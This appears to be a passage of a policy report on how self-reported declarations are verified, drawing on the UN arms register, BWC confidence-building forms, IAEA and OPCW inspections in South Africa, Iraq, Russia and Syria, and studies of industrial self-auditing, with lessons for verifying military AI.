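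### The arms register and the cyber survey

The recent growth in biological reporting might not last. Participation in the UN Register of Conventional Arms grew for a decade and then fell. The General Assembly created the Register in December 1991, after the Gulf War had revealed the size of the arsenal Iraq had been able to import. Every year governments may report their imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. About 95 states reported for 1992 and about 126 for 2001. The total then fell to 72 for 2009 and 52 for 2011, and it has remained far below its peak.

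Much of the decline came from governments that had nothing to report and stopped filing forms to say so. Readers lose relatively little information as a result, because most large exporters continued to take part and every sale has two parties. If an exporter reports selling 20 tanks, outsiders learn about the sale even if the buyer never files a report. If both report, outsiders can investigate any discrepancy. The biological forms can't be cross-checked this way, because only the reporting government knows what happens inside its laboratories. Military AI would be more like biology in this respect, except where one state buys its systems from another.

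States that report regularly can also stop for political reasons. China stopped reporting to the Register in the late 1990s because the United States had included US arms sales to Taiwan in its own reports, and resumed only in 2007. Observers could learn nothing new about China's arms trade from this absence, which was a protest over Taiwan's status.

The other record is much newer and concerns conduct in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure and should respond to requests for help. Australia, Mexico and other states then proposed a national survey in which each government describes how it carries out the norms. In 2021 a working group open to all UN members encouraged governments to use the survey, and UNIDIR put it online.

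The cyber survey has no annual deadline, so it has no yearly participation rate to compare with the other two. Governments can complete it without publishing their answers, and few have published them. It works mainly as a checklist. A foreign ministry can use it to find out that nobody is responsible for answering another country's request for help during an attack, and then ask for training. The survey does little to reassure rivals, because the norms that matter most to them concern secret operations. A state that had planted malicious code in a neighbour's power grid could still accurately describe its laws and its emergency response team.

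### A step or a substitute

As with military AI, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention disagree about whether voluntary measures prepare for binding rules or replace them. Some delegations at the 2025 talks said they would rather develop verification than improve the reports. Others regard voluntary measures as a way to test ideas that a verification system might later use.

In 1995 the convention's parties began negotiating a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and allowed international teams to visit facilities and investigate suspected violations. Chevrier's *Doubts about confidence* (1998), written during the negotiations, called such a protocol a necessary foundation. According to Chevrier, confidence-building generally helps only with countries that are partly trusted. A report adds little to one's view of a trusted ally, and other states won't believe a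 report from a state they deeply distrust.

Shearer and colleagues note that Chevrier and others saw the poor value of the early reports as another reason to negotiate a mandatory scheme. On that account, the voluntary scheme's disappointing results were a step towards the protocol.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would fail to catch violators while exposing biodefence work and commercial secrets. This argument resembles the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The talks stopped, though Guthrie observes in a December 2025 report that the negotiating group could have continued, as a number of delegates wanted at the time, if it had not needed consensus (CBW Events 2025). The voluntary reports remained and received more attention because there was nothing else. They took the protocol's place after it failed,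 but there is little sign that they caused the failure, since the American objections were about the protocol itself.

Europe's experience looks like the opposite. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from East and West agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Inviting foreign observers was optional. The early notices often gave little detail. In 1981, for example, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near Poland without giving the number of troops.

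Eleven years after Helsinki, the same 35 states adopted much stricter measures in Stockholm. They lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the notice period to 42 days. They also accepted inspections that the host could not refuse, up to three a year in each country. The agreement was still a political commitment, not a treaty. In Vienna in November 1990, the states added an annual exchange of data on their forces, with visits to check it. That same week 22 of them, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The treaty set legal limits on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and provided for inspections.

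The 1990 treaty might have been agreed even if no state had announced a manoeuvre in the 1970s, because better relations between East and West may have produced both the treaty and the Stockholm inspections. The Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades and changed its position only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military and announced large unilateral cuts in 1988. By the time the treaty was ready, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe.

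The two cases also differ in other ways, any of which could explain why only one process ended in a treaty. Tanks are large and have no civilian use, while a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Satellites could check whether a Soviet army had gone on manoeuvres, so a false notice was risky from the beginning. The European treaty had 22 signatories in two blocs, and the biological protocol had to satisfy well over a hundred states. Two cases are too few to determine which of these differences mattered. The need for consensus is a weak explanation by itself, because the European states needed it too.

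A more promising approach is to look for parts of a voluntary scheme in a later binding one. The Arms Trade Treaty has been in force since 2014. Its drafters adopted the Register's seven categories of weapon and allowed states to submit the same information to both. Governments already knew how to use the Register's definitions, which made the treaty easier to draft, though this doesn't prove that it would have failed without the Register. Even under the treaty, a legal duty does not guarantee reports. In the first years, more than four in five of the states that owed a report on their arms transfers sent one, but by the early 2020s the share was closer to two in three.

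States can also stop honouring their commitments to share military information. Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedures to ask Russia to explain the troops massing on Ukraine's border, and Russia did not answer.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are now attempting both kinds of measure. Since 2023 a working group open to all of them has discussed how to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records a consensus by February 2026 that the next review conference, due in 2027, should set up a separate group on compliance and verification. The parties disagreed about what that group should discuss. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the articles that ban biological weapons and require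 states to destroy them, while many others wanted a wider scope.

In August the working group provisionally agreed its whole section on voluntary reporting and almost all of the detailed points that the verification talks might cover. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one remaining difficulty was whether any future arrangements could be legally binding. Both texts advanced in the same week, which is evidence against the fear that progress on one must come at the expense of the other. But the verification text only provides for more talks, which are much easier to accept than inspections.

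No agreed passage is settled until every party accepts the whole report. The convention's annual meeting in December 2025 could not even adopt a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The working group had five days to finish when its last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. António Guterres noted in a video message that day that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

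## Declarations that inspectors later checked

Nuclear and chemical arms control also begins with governments reporting on themselves. Unlike the biological weapons reports, these declarations are a treaty obligation, and inspectors check them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical weapons. In a few cases, a long public record shows what a government declared, what outsiders later found and how many years passed in between.

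### How inspectors test a declaration

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state gives the agency an inventory of its nuclear material, describes the plants that hold it and reports later changes. Inspectors compare those reports with each plant's accounting records, count the containers and measure some of them with their own instruments. They also leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

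The central calculation compares recorded stock with measured stock, as in a shop's stocktake. If a plant starts a period with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg at the end. If the measured stock is 103 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

Stock on the books = 100 + 20 − 15 = 105 kg

Material unaccounted for = 105 − 103 = 2 kg

No measurement is exact, so the inspectors need to know how large a gap ordinary error could produce. If the uncertainty of the whole balance is 0.5 kg (one standard deviation), a gap of 2 kg is four standard deviations. Errors that follow a bell curve produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 16,000 balances. The inspectors would therefore investigate, and might find material stuck in the pipes, a faulty scale or unrecorded waste. If they rule these out, they have to take seriously the possibility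 that someone removed the material.

The same 2 kg would mean little if the uncertainty were also 2 kg. This is a problem at the largest plants. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1% has a standard deviation of 80 kg, while the IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a first bomb. Even at a small plant, a thief could take 0.5 kg in each of four periods without causing a suspicious gap in any of them. Inspectors respond by drawing up balances more often, adding up the gaps over time and relying more on cameras and seals.

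A balance can also come out perfectly when something is badly wrong:

| What happened | Stock on the books | Measured stock | Gap | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg disappears and the operator does not alter the books | 105 kg | 103 kg | 2 kg | The balance itself |
| 2 kg disappears and the operator records a shipment of 17 kg instead of 15 kg | 103 kg | 103 kg | 0 kg | The receiver's record of 15 kg |
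| Nothing disappears, but a secret plant elsewhere makes another 30 kg | 105 kg | 105 kg | 0 kg | Nothing in this plant's accounts |

Inspectors call a declaration correct if its contents are true, and complete if it omits nothing the state had to declare. A false shipping record makes a declaration incorrect, and a secret plant makes it incomplete. Inspectors check correctness mostly by measuring carefully at known places. To check completeness, they look for things the declared activities cannot explain, such as an unusual isotope in a dust sample or a purchase of equipment that no declared plant uses.

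The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a similar method to weapons. Within 30 days of becoming bound by it, a state must declare the types, quantities and locations of its chemical weapons and the facilities that made them. Inspectors count the declared munitions, take samples and then watch the state destroy everything on the list. Chemical companies that handle certain dangerous substances are subject to separate declarations and routine inspections. A state that suspects another of leaving something out can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but no state used this power in the convention's first 25 years.

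### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement that September. It had enriched uranium for years without full inspections, and other governments suspected that it had built weapons. The IAEA's member states therefore asked the agency to check whether the country's inventory was complete (IAEA, *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations*, 1992). The inspectors found no evidence that anything was missing.

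On 24 March 1993, 18 months after the safeguards agreement, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had secretly built nuclear bombs. It had completed six and was working on a seventh when it ended the programme. Before the country joined the treaty, workers had dismantled the bombs and returned the uranium to the stock that South Africa later declared. Inspectors had been accounting for this uranium for over a year without being told that it came from bombs.

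South Africa's declaration wasn't false, because it covered the material and the treaty did not require a history of how the country had used it.

De Klerk's announcement raised the new question of whether South Africa had kept a bomb's worth of uranium. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), written by three IAEA officials, describes how the agency added nuclear weapons experts to its team. Inspectors had already spent months comparing old operating records with accounts and measurements, and they depended heavily on South Africa for access to closed plants. They could use the enrichment plant's daily records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced. In 1993 the agency concluded that this amount was consistent with the declared stock.

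### Iraq before and after the Gulf War

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. It declared its research reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors regularly confirmed that the fuel was there. They did so again in November 1990, when Iraq had already begun a crash programme to make a bomb from that fuel. The Gulf War stopped the programme before Iraq extracted any of the uranium, so the inspectors' count was accurate.

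After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors far wider powers. Iraq's nuclear declaration that April covered little beyond the material the IAEA already knew about. In June, inspectors acting on American intelligence tried to enter a military site at Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed trucks leaving with huge magnets for enriching uranium. In July Iraq admitted to several enrichment projects. In September inspectors in Baghdad found papers on the design of a bomb. When they refused to give the papers up, Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days. Exposing the outline of the nuclear programme had taken about five months.

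Inspectors took four years to uncover the biological programme. Iraq denied having had an offensive one, but suppliers' records showed that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, which hospitals use in small amounts. Inspectors could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Their method was much like the nuclear material balance, with imports in place of the opening stock. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to a chicken farm where it had stored more than half a million pages of documents.

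### Russia's account of the Soviet biological programme

In 1992 Russia used one of the voluntary biological weapons forms to acknowledge an offensive programme that began in the Soviet Union in 1946 and continued until March 1992. This meant that the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975. However, Russia described mainly research and development and denied that there had been stockpiles.

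Britain and the United States already had reason to doubt this account. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described a large weapons programme hidden behind civilian research. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four institutes and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the civilian organisation that ran much of the programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and described production on an industrial scale. Some of his figures rest largely on his own word, but in 1995 American specialists saw production equipment on an enormous scale at an anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk that Kazakhstan had inherited at independence.

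Russia never gave the same access to its military laboratories. A 1992 agreement with Britain and the United States allowed visits to some civilian sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to continue the work. The declaration is therefore still disputed after 34 years. Since 2021 the US State Department has concluded that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

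### Syria's declaration, from 2013 to November 2026

Until 2013, Syria denied having a chemical weapons programme and had told a UN Security Council committee that it had no such weapons, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024). In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and in September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

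In October 2013 President Bashar al-Assad's government submitted its initial declaration, which listed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, after an amendment, 27 production facilities. The chemicals had left the country by June 2014. The OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemicals by January 2016 and of the facilities by July 2018. The process was a considerable success as a check on the declaration's correctness.

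In April 2014, six months after the declaration, a separate OPCW team began checking whether it was complete. Syria told the team that original documents did not exist or could not be obtained, so the team had to reconstruct the programme from interviews, site visits and samples, with Syrian officials present throughout. According to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), these efforts led Syria to amend its declaration 17 times, adding another production facility, four research facilities, work on five more chemical agents and several thousand munitions. One early addition, in July 2014, was a plant for making the poison ricin, as Fox News' *Chemical weapons watchdog says Syria declared program to produce ricin* reported. Syria said it had disposed of all the ricin before the convention took effect there.

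Even after the amendments, the team could not account for several hundred tonnes of chemicals and thousands of munitions. Syria had declared some of these but could not prove what had happened to them. Without production records, inspectors lacked a reliable starting total for their calculations. From April 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and regular consultations stopped.

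Evidence from attacks also suggested that Syria's declaration was incomplete. By September 2023 OPCW investigators had confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 20 cases, 14 of them involving chlorine. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, so its use does not by itself reveal a secret stockpile, but sarin has no civilian use. UN and OPCW investigators held the government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017, more than a year after the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemicals Syria had declared.

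The Assad government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and archives. Information available to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026, more than twelve and a half years after the initial declaration, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these locations, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

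Syria declared the new finds in June, including another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting in September. In July the OPCW restored the rights Syria had lost in 2021. In August inspectors confirmed that stocks matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Syria has also handed over about 100,000 documents, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, a report by Jeles (2026) for the state news agency.

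The search for chemical weapons in Syria continues. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November an OPCW team identified what it believes to be more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. In May, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised since 2014 were still open, and Syrian authorities were investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate, partly because Israeli air strikes hit weapons sites after Assad's fall.

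### What exposed the omissions

Access was most useful when inspectors could choose where to go. From 2013 the OPCW had an immediate and unrestricted right to visit any place in Syria, but to use it the OPCW needed visas, security and a government willing to answer questions. Iraq was also uncooperative, but it had just lost a war, and the Security Council was prepared to enforce the inspectors' demands.

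Officials find it hard to dispute samples, because surfaces can hold traces of a chemical or of enriched uranium long after cleaning. In 2015 OPCW inspectors reported traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX at a Syrian research site where the government had not declared such work. Samples usually don't settle the questions they raise. For example, they can show that someone handled a nerve agent in a building, but not how many bombs were filled.

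Inspectors used records to work out quantities. In South Africa, they used them to compare what a plant could have produced with what was in store. In Syria, even the absence of records was informative, because the government claimed to have run a programme for decades without keeping papers on it. But missing records do not prove that a declaration is false. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, as it said, but had kept too little evidence to prove it.

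Defectors and foreign intelligence services mainly helped inspectors decide where to look, but they could be badly wrong. An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used the story to argue for the 2003 invasion. Inspectors were valuable partly because they could test such claims on site.

Suspicion usually came much earlier than proof. The OPCW had serious doubts about Syria's declaration within six months but found the undeclared bombs only after Assad had gone. Inspections were only part of the reason that the facts emerged. South Africa disclosed its bombs under a president who had decided to give them up, Iraq confessed after a defeat, and Russia made a partial admission after the Soviet Union ended. In Syria, though, the OPCW had recorded its doubts since 2014, so inspectors had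 a list of questions ready as soon as a new government was willing to answer them.

### What a truthful declaration gained

In 1993 de Klerk announced that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear bombs. Neighbours that had long suspected the country of building them would have had little reason to believe the announcement by itself. The IAEA's accounts gave them evidence that did not depend on the government's honesty alone. South Africa joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, in 1995. Its move to majority rule in 1994 did more for its reputation than any inspection, but the checks removed one reason for other countries to isolate it.

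Syria's new government has similarly gained from a declaration that both sides can accept, which is more useful to it than one that only its friends believe. Britain, France and the United States, which had spent a decade accusing Damascus of deception, praised the new government's cooperation. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Russia, which had long accused the OPCW of bias, questioned how quickly the organisation assigned blame for the weapons found in May. Russia still welcomed the decision to restore Syria's rights.

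Iraq shows the limits of this benefit. In 2002 it declared that it had no weapons of mass destruction left, which later searches found essentially true. Inspectors who returned that November found no active programme, and in March 2003 the IAEA reported that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Verification gave other governments good reason to doubt the case for war, but it did not persuade the United States to trust a government that had lied to inspectors for years.

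### Did safeguards fail in Iraq?

Sceptics of verification often point out that Iraq was under safeguards while it was trying to build a bomb. If inspectors can visit a country for years and miss a huge weapons programme, inspections may give governments false reassurance. A mistaken all-clear from an international agency may even be worse than a false self-report, because people are more likely to believe it.

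The criticism fairly describes safeguards before 1991. Inspectors checked whether Iraq's declared fuel was still in place and correctly found that it was. They did not look for other plants, some of which were at Tuwaitha, in buildings they did not routinely visit. Safeguards agreements already entitled the IAEA to ask whether a declaration was complete, but in practice it had concentrated on declared material.

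In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Samples indicated that it had done so more than once, and American satellite images showed what looked like hidden waste stores. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Inspectors had found the inconsistency within a year, but they could not make North Korea let them into the sites.

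PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from an American government laboratory, traces the Additional Protocol to these events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. The IAEA's board approved the model text in 1997. A state that accepts it has to describe much more than its nuclear material, including:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if no nuclear material is involved
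- uranium mines
- the manufacture of centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment
- exports of such equipment
- every building on a nuclear site

Inspectors can ask to visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They can take samples there and request access elsewhere to resolve a question.

The protocol makes it easier to check whether a state's declarations are complete because it gives inspectors more statements to compare. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, and the state has to make or import their parts. A government that wants to hide the plant must now keep several declarations consistent with each other and with other states' export records.

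For a state with only a safeguards agreement, the IAEA normally concludes each year that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol and the IAEA has finished a broader evaluation, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

There is some evidence that the wider duty makes governments more candid. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium with lasers four years earlier. But the protocol is voluntary and does not cover every state. More than 140 states have accepted it, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Libya had no protocol in force when it bought centrifuges on the black market, though it was under ordinary safeguards. British and American intelligence had uncovered much of that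 programme by the time Libya gave it up in December 2003.

Iraq's record is a good reason not to limit inspections to what a state chooses to declare. It gives little support for trusting declarations without inspection, because Iraq's reports would have looked just as reassuring if inspectors had never visited.

### The lies that nobody found

Case histories cannot show how often verification works. They leave out governments that successfully hid a programme, so they cannot reveal what share of lies inspectors catch. They also leave out many routine successes, because few people write about a country whose uranium accounts balance every year. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, draws on inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya and warns that success there does not guarantee success next time.

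Military AI would be harder to check by these methods because software can't be weighed and leaves no physical residue. A news item in NonProArchive's *South Africa* (2023) recounts that the South African government said it had destroyed all the weapon components, including drawings and computer software. Inspectors could measure the uranium, but no instrument could detect whether somebody had kept a copy of the software. A ministry could likewise delete a forbidden AI model in front of witnesses and keep another copy elsewhere. Data centres are easier to find because they are large, but the same machines can run both permitted and forbidden software.

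Evidence from records and people carries over better to AI. An AI project leaves contracts, test results and computer logs, and its engineers remember what they built. An inspector could compare these sources much as the IAEA compared South Africa's operating records with its uranium, but only if the records survive. A voluntary scheme that asked ministries to keep their test results and logs for ten years, even without showing them to anyone, would give later inspectors a baseline that inspectors in Syria never had.

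## Studies of self-assessment in other industries

Industrial regulation allows something close to a controlled experiment, which was not possible with inspections in Iraq or Syria. A regulator can change the rules for some factories, leave others alone and measure what each group emits. Researchers have also followed thousands of companies, some of which joined a voluntary scheme and some of which did not.

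### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid the outside auditor who signed its report, and had so much influence over the auditor that the system worked much like self-assessment.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones.

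Under the new rules the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

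Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant costs roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. They reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% were. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where an invented number is least likely to be noticed.

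| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the new rules had simply attracted more honest auditors.

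The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to clean up, as the regulator rarely took harsh action over smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by up to half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

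The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers changed everything at once, so they can't say how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but this comparison was not randomised. The emissions result also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. The two-year experiment may also have been too short for auditors and the people who recheck their work to start colluding.

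### A form signed by the chief executive

The American chemical industry tried self-assessment without requiring outside checks. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of chemical companies. The industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Every year each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had not expelled any company for falling short when King and Lenox (2000) published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

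King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions reports that American law required from both members and non-members, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Outsiders could therefore learn little about a company's conduct from its membership, which may have helped dirty firms blend in with clean ones. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. The programme's failure is visible only in such comparisons, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same decade, and a typical member could truthfully advertise impressive progress.

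Companies chose whether to join, so an unmeasured difference between members and non-members could explain the members' slower improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look more polluting. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. However, few firms joined or left after 1990, so this test relied on little data.

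Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the problem of self-selection more directly. Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To estimate the effect of joining, they used factors that influenced a firm's decision to join but should not otherwise have affected its pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. If any of these factors also affected pollution in some other way, that would distort the estimate.

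Self-regulation appears to have a better record on accidents than on pollution. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, lists a companion study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran among those in which self-regulation improved performance. This is possibly because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. A company that already wants to avoid accidents can benefit from a checklist and other firms' advice, even if nobody checks its answers.

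From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor, but the studies found no clear benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared how accidents changed at members' and non-members' facilities after the rule took effect. Across a larger sample of 1,136 facilities, the average effect was again insignificant. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit. An average could also hide improvements at some plants.

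The Gujarat experiment suggests two reasons why certification may have achieved so little. The chemical companies hired their own certifiers, as Gujarat's factories had hired their auditors under the old rules. The certifiers also examined how a company managed its risks, and a company can have a good procedure for reviewing its emissions without reducing them. The engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution itself.

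### Companies that turn themselves in

A company risks more by reporting its own violation than by publishing a favourable self-assessment, because the authorities can punish the violation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) encourages such reports by reducing fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) describe the terms of its Audit Policy in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. If a company finds a violation through systematic self-auditing, reports it unprompted within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and cooperates, the EPA waives the part of the fine that is based on the violation's seriousness. If the company meets the other conditions but has no systematic audit programme, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify.

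Pfaff and Sanchirico found that over 90% of the violations that companies disclosed involved reporting and record-keeping, and that the disclosed violations were minor compared with the ones inspectors found. Companies might be disclosing small violations to draw attention away from larger ones, or missing paperwork may just be the easiest thing for an internal audit to find.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators treated disclosure as a sign of good self-policing and moved inspections and other enforcement elsewhere. This complicates the evidence on compliance, because inspectors who visit a plant less often will find fewer violations there. In a 2008 version of the research, Toffel and Short also found fewer abnormal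 events that released toxic pollution, which is reassuring because this measure depends less on inspections. But they found these effects only at facilities with clean past records, and found no evidence that facilities with a history of violations improved after promising to police themselves.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep such promises, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act (hundreds of them, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*). Companies were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because such companies mainly want the threat to go away. Facilities with poor records were again the least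 likely to keep their promises.

Both studies cover companies that chose to come forward, so a new manager who cared about pollution could explain both the disclosure and the improvement that followed. Fear of discovery may also affect who comes forward. In a 2007 draft, Toffel and Short found that companies reported themselves mostly when they expected to be caught, for example after an inspection. Other researchers, however, found no link between inspections and the use of the policy.

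The size of the reward for self-assessment also matters. Several American states passed laws that protected companies from penalties for violations they found in their own audits, and Guerrero and Innes compared pollution from industries in different states between 1989 and 2003. Pollution tended to fall under limited protection but rose under sweeping immunity, since a company that can escape any penalty by reporting a violation has less reason to prevent it. However, the states chose their own laws, and those with generous ones may have differed in other ways that affected pollution.

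### Guards for hire

Private security companies are closer to the subject of international peace and security, and they often work where the local government is too weak to supervise them. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Switzerland then sponsored talks among governments, companies and human rights groups, which led to the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers in 2010. The code restricts the use of force and requires companies to vet and train their guards and to report incidents.

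Signing the code committed a company to very little at first, and more than 700 companies had signed by 2013. That year its supporters founded an association in Geneva to oversee the code, with board seats divided equally among companies, governments and civil society groups. Far fewer companies joined the association once membership involved fees and scrutiny.

Members assess themselves against the code every year. They must also be certified to a recognised standard by an independent auditor, although the company hires the auditor, as in the chemical industry. The association's staff compare the self-assessments with other information, visit some operations in the field and receive complaints, and the board can suspend or expel a member. Monitors can therefore use the self-assessment as a starting point and ask to see the training records a company says it keeps.

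The association cannot fine anyone, so its influence comes largely from customers. The US State Department has required membership for its main contracts for protecting diplomats, and Swiss law requires security companies that operate abroad from Switzerland to adhere to the code. A company that depends on such clients can lose its business if it loses its membership. The clients of the Russian mercenary group Wagner did not ask it to join, and it never did. UN experts accused Wagner of grave abuses in the Central African Republic.

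There is no good evidence on whether membership reduces abuses by members. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report their emissions. No equivalent register exists for private guards' conduct, and the companies most willing to join were probably already among the more careful.

### What the effective schemes had in common

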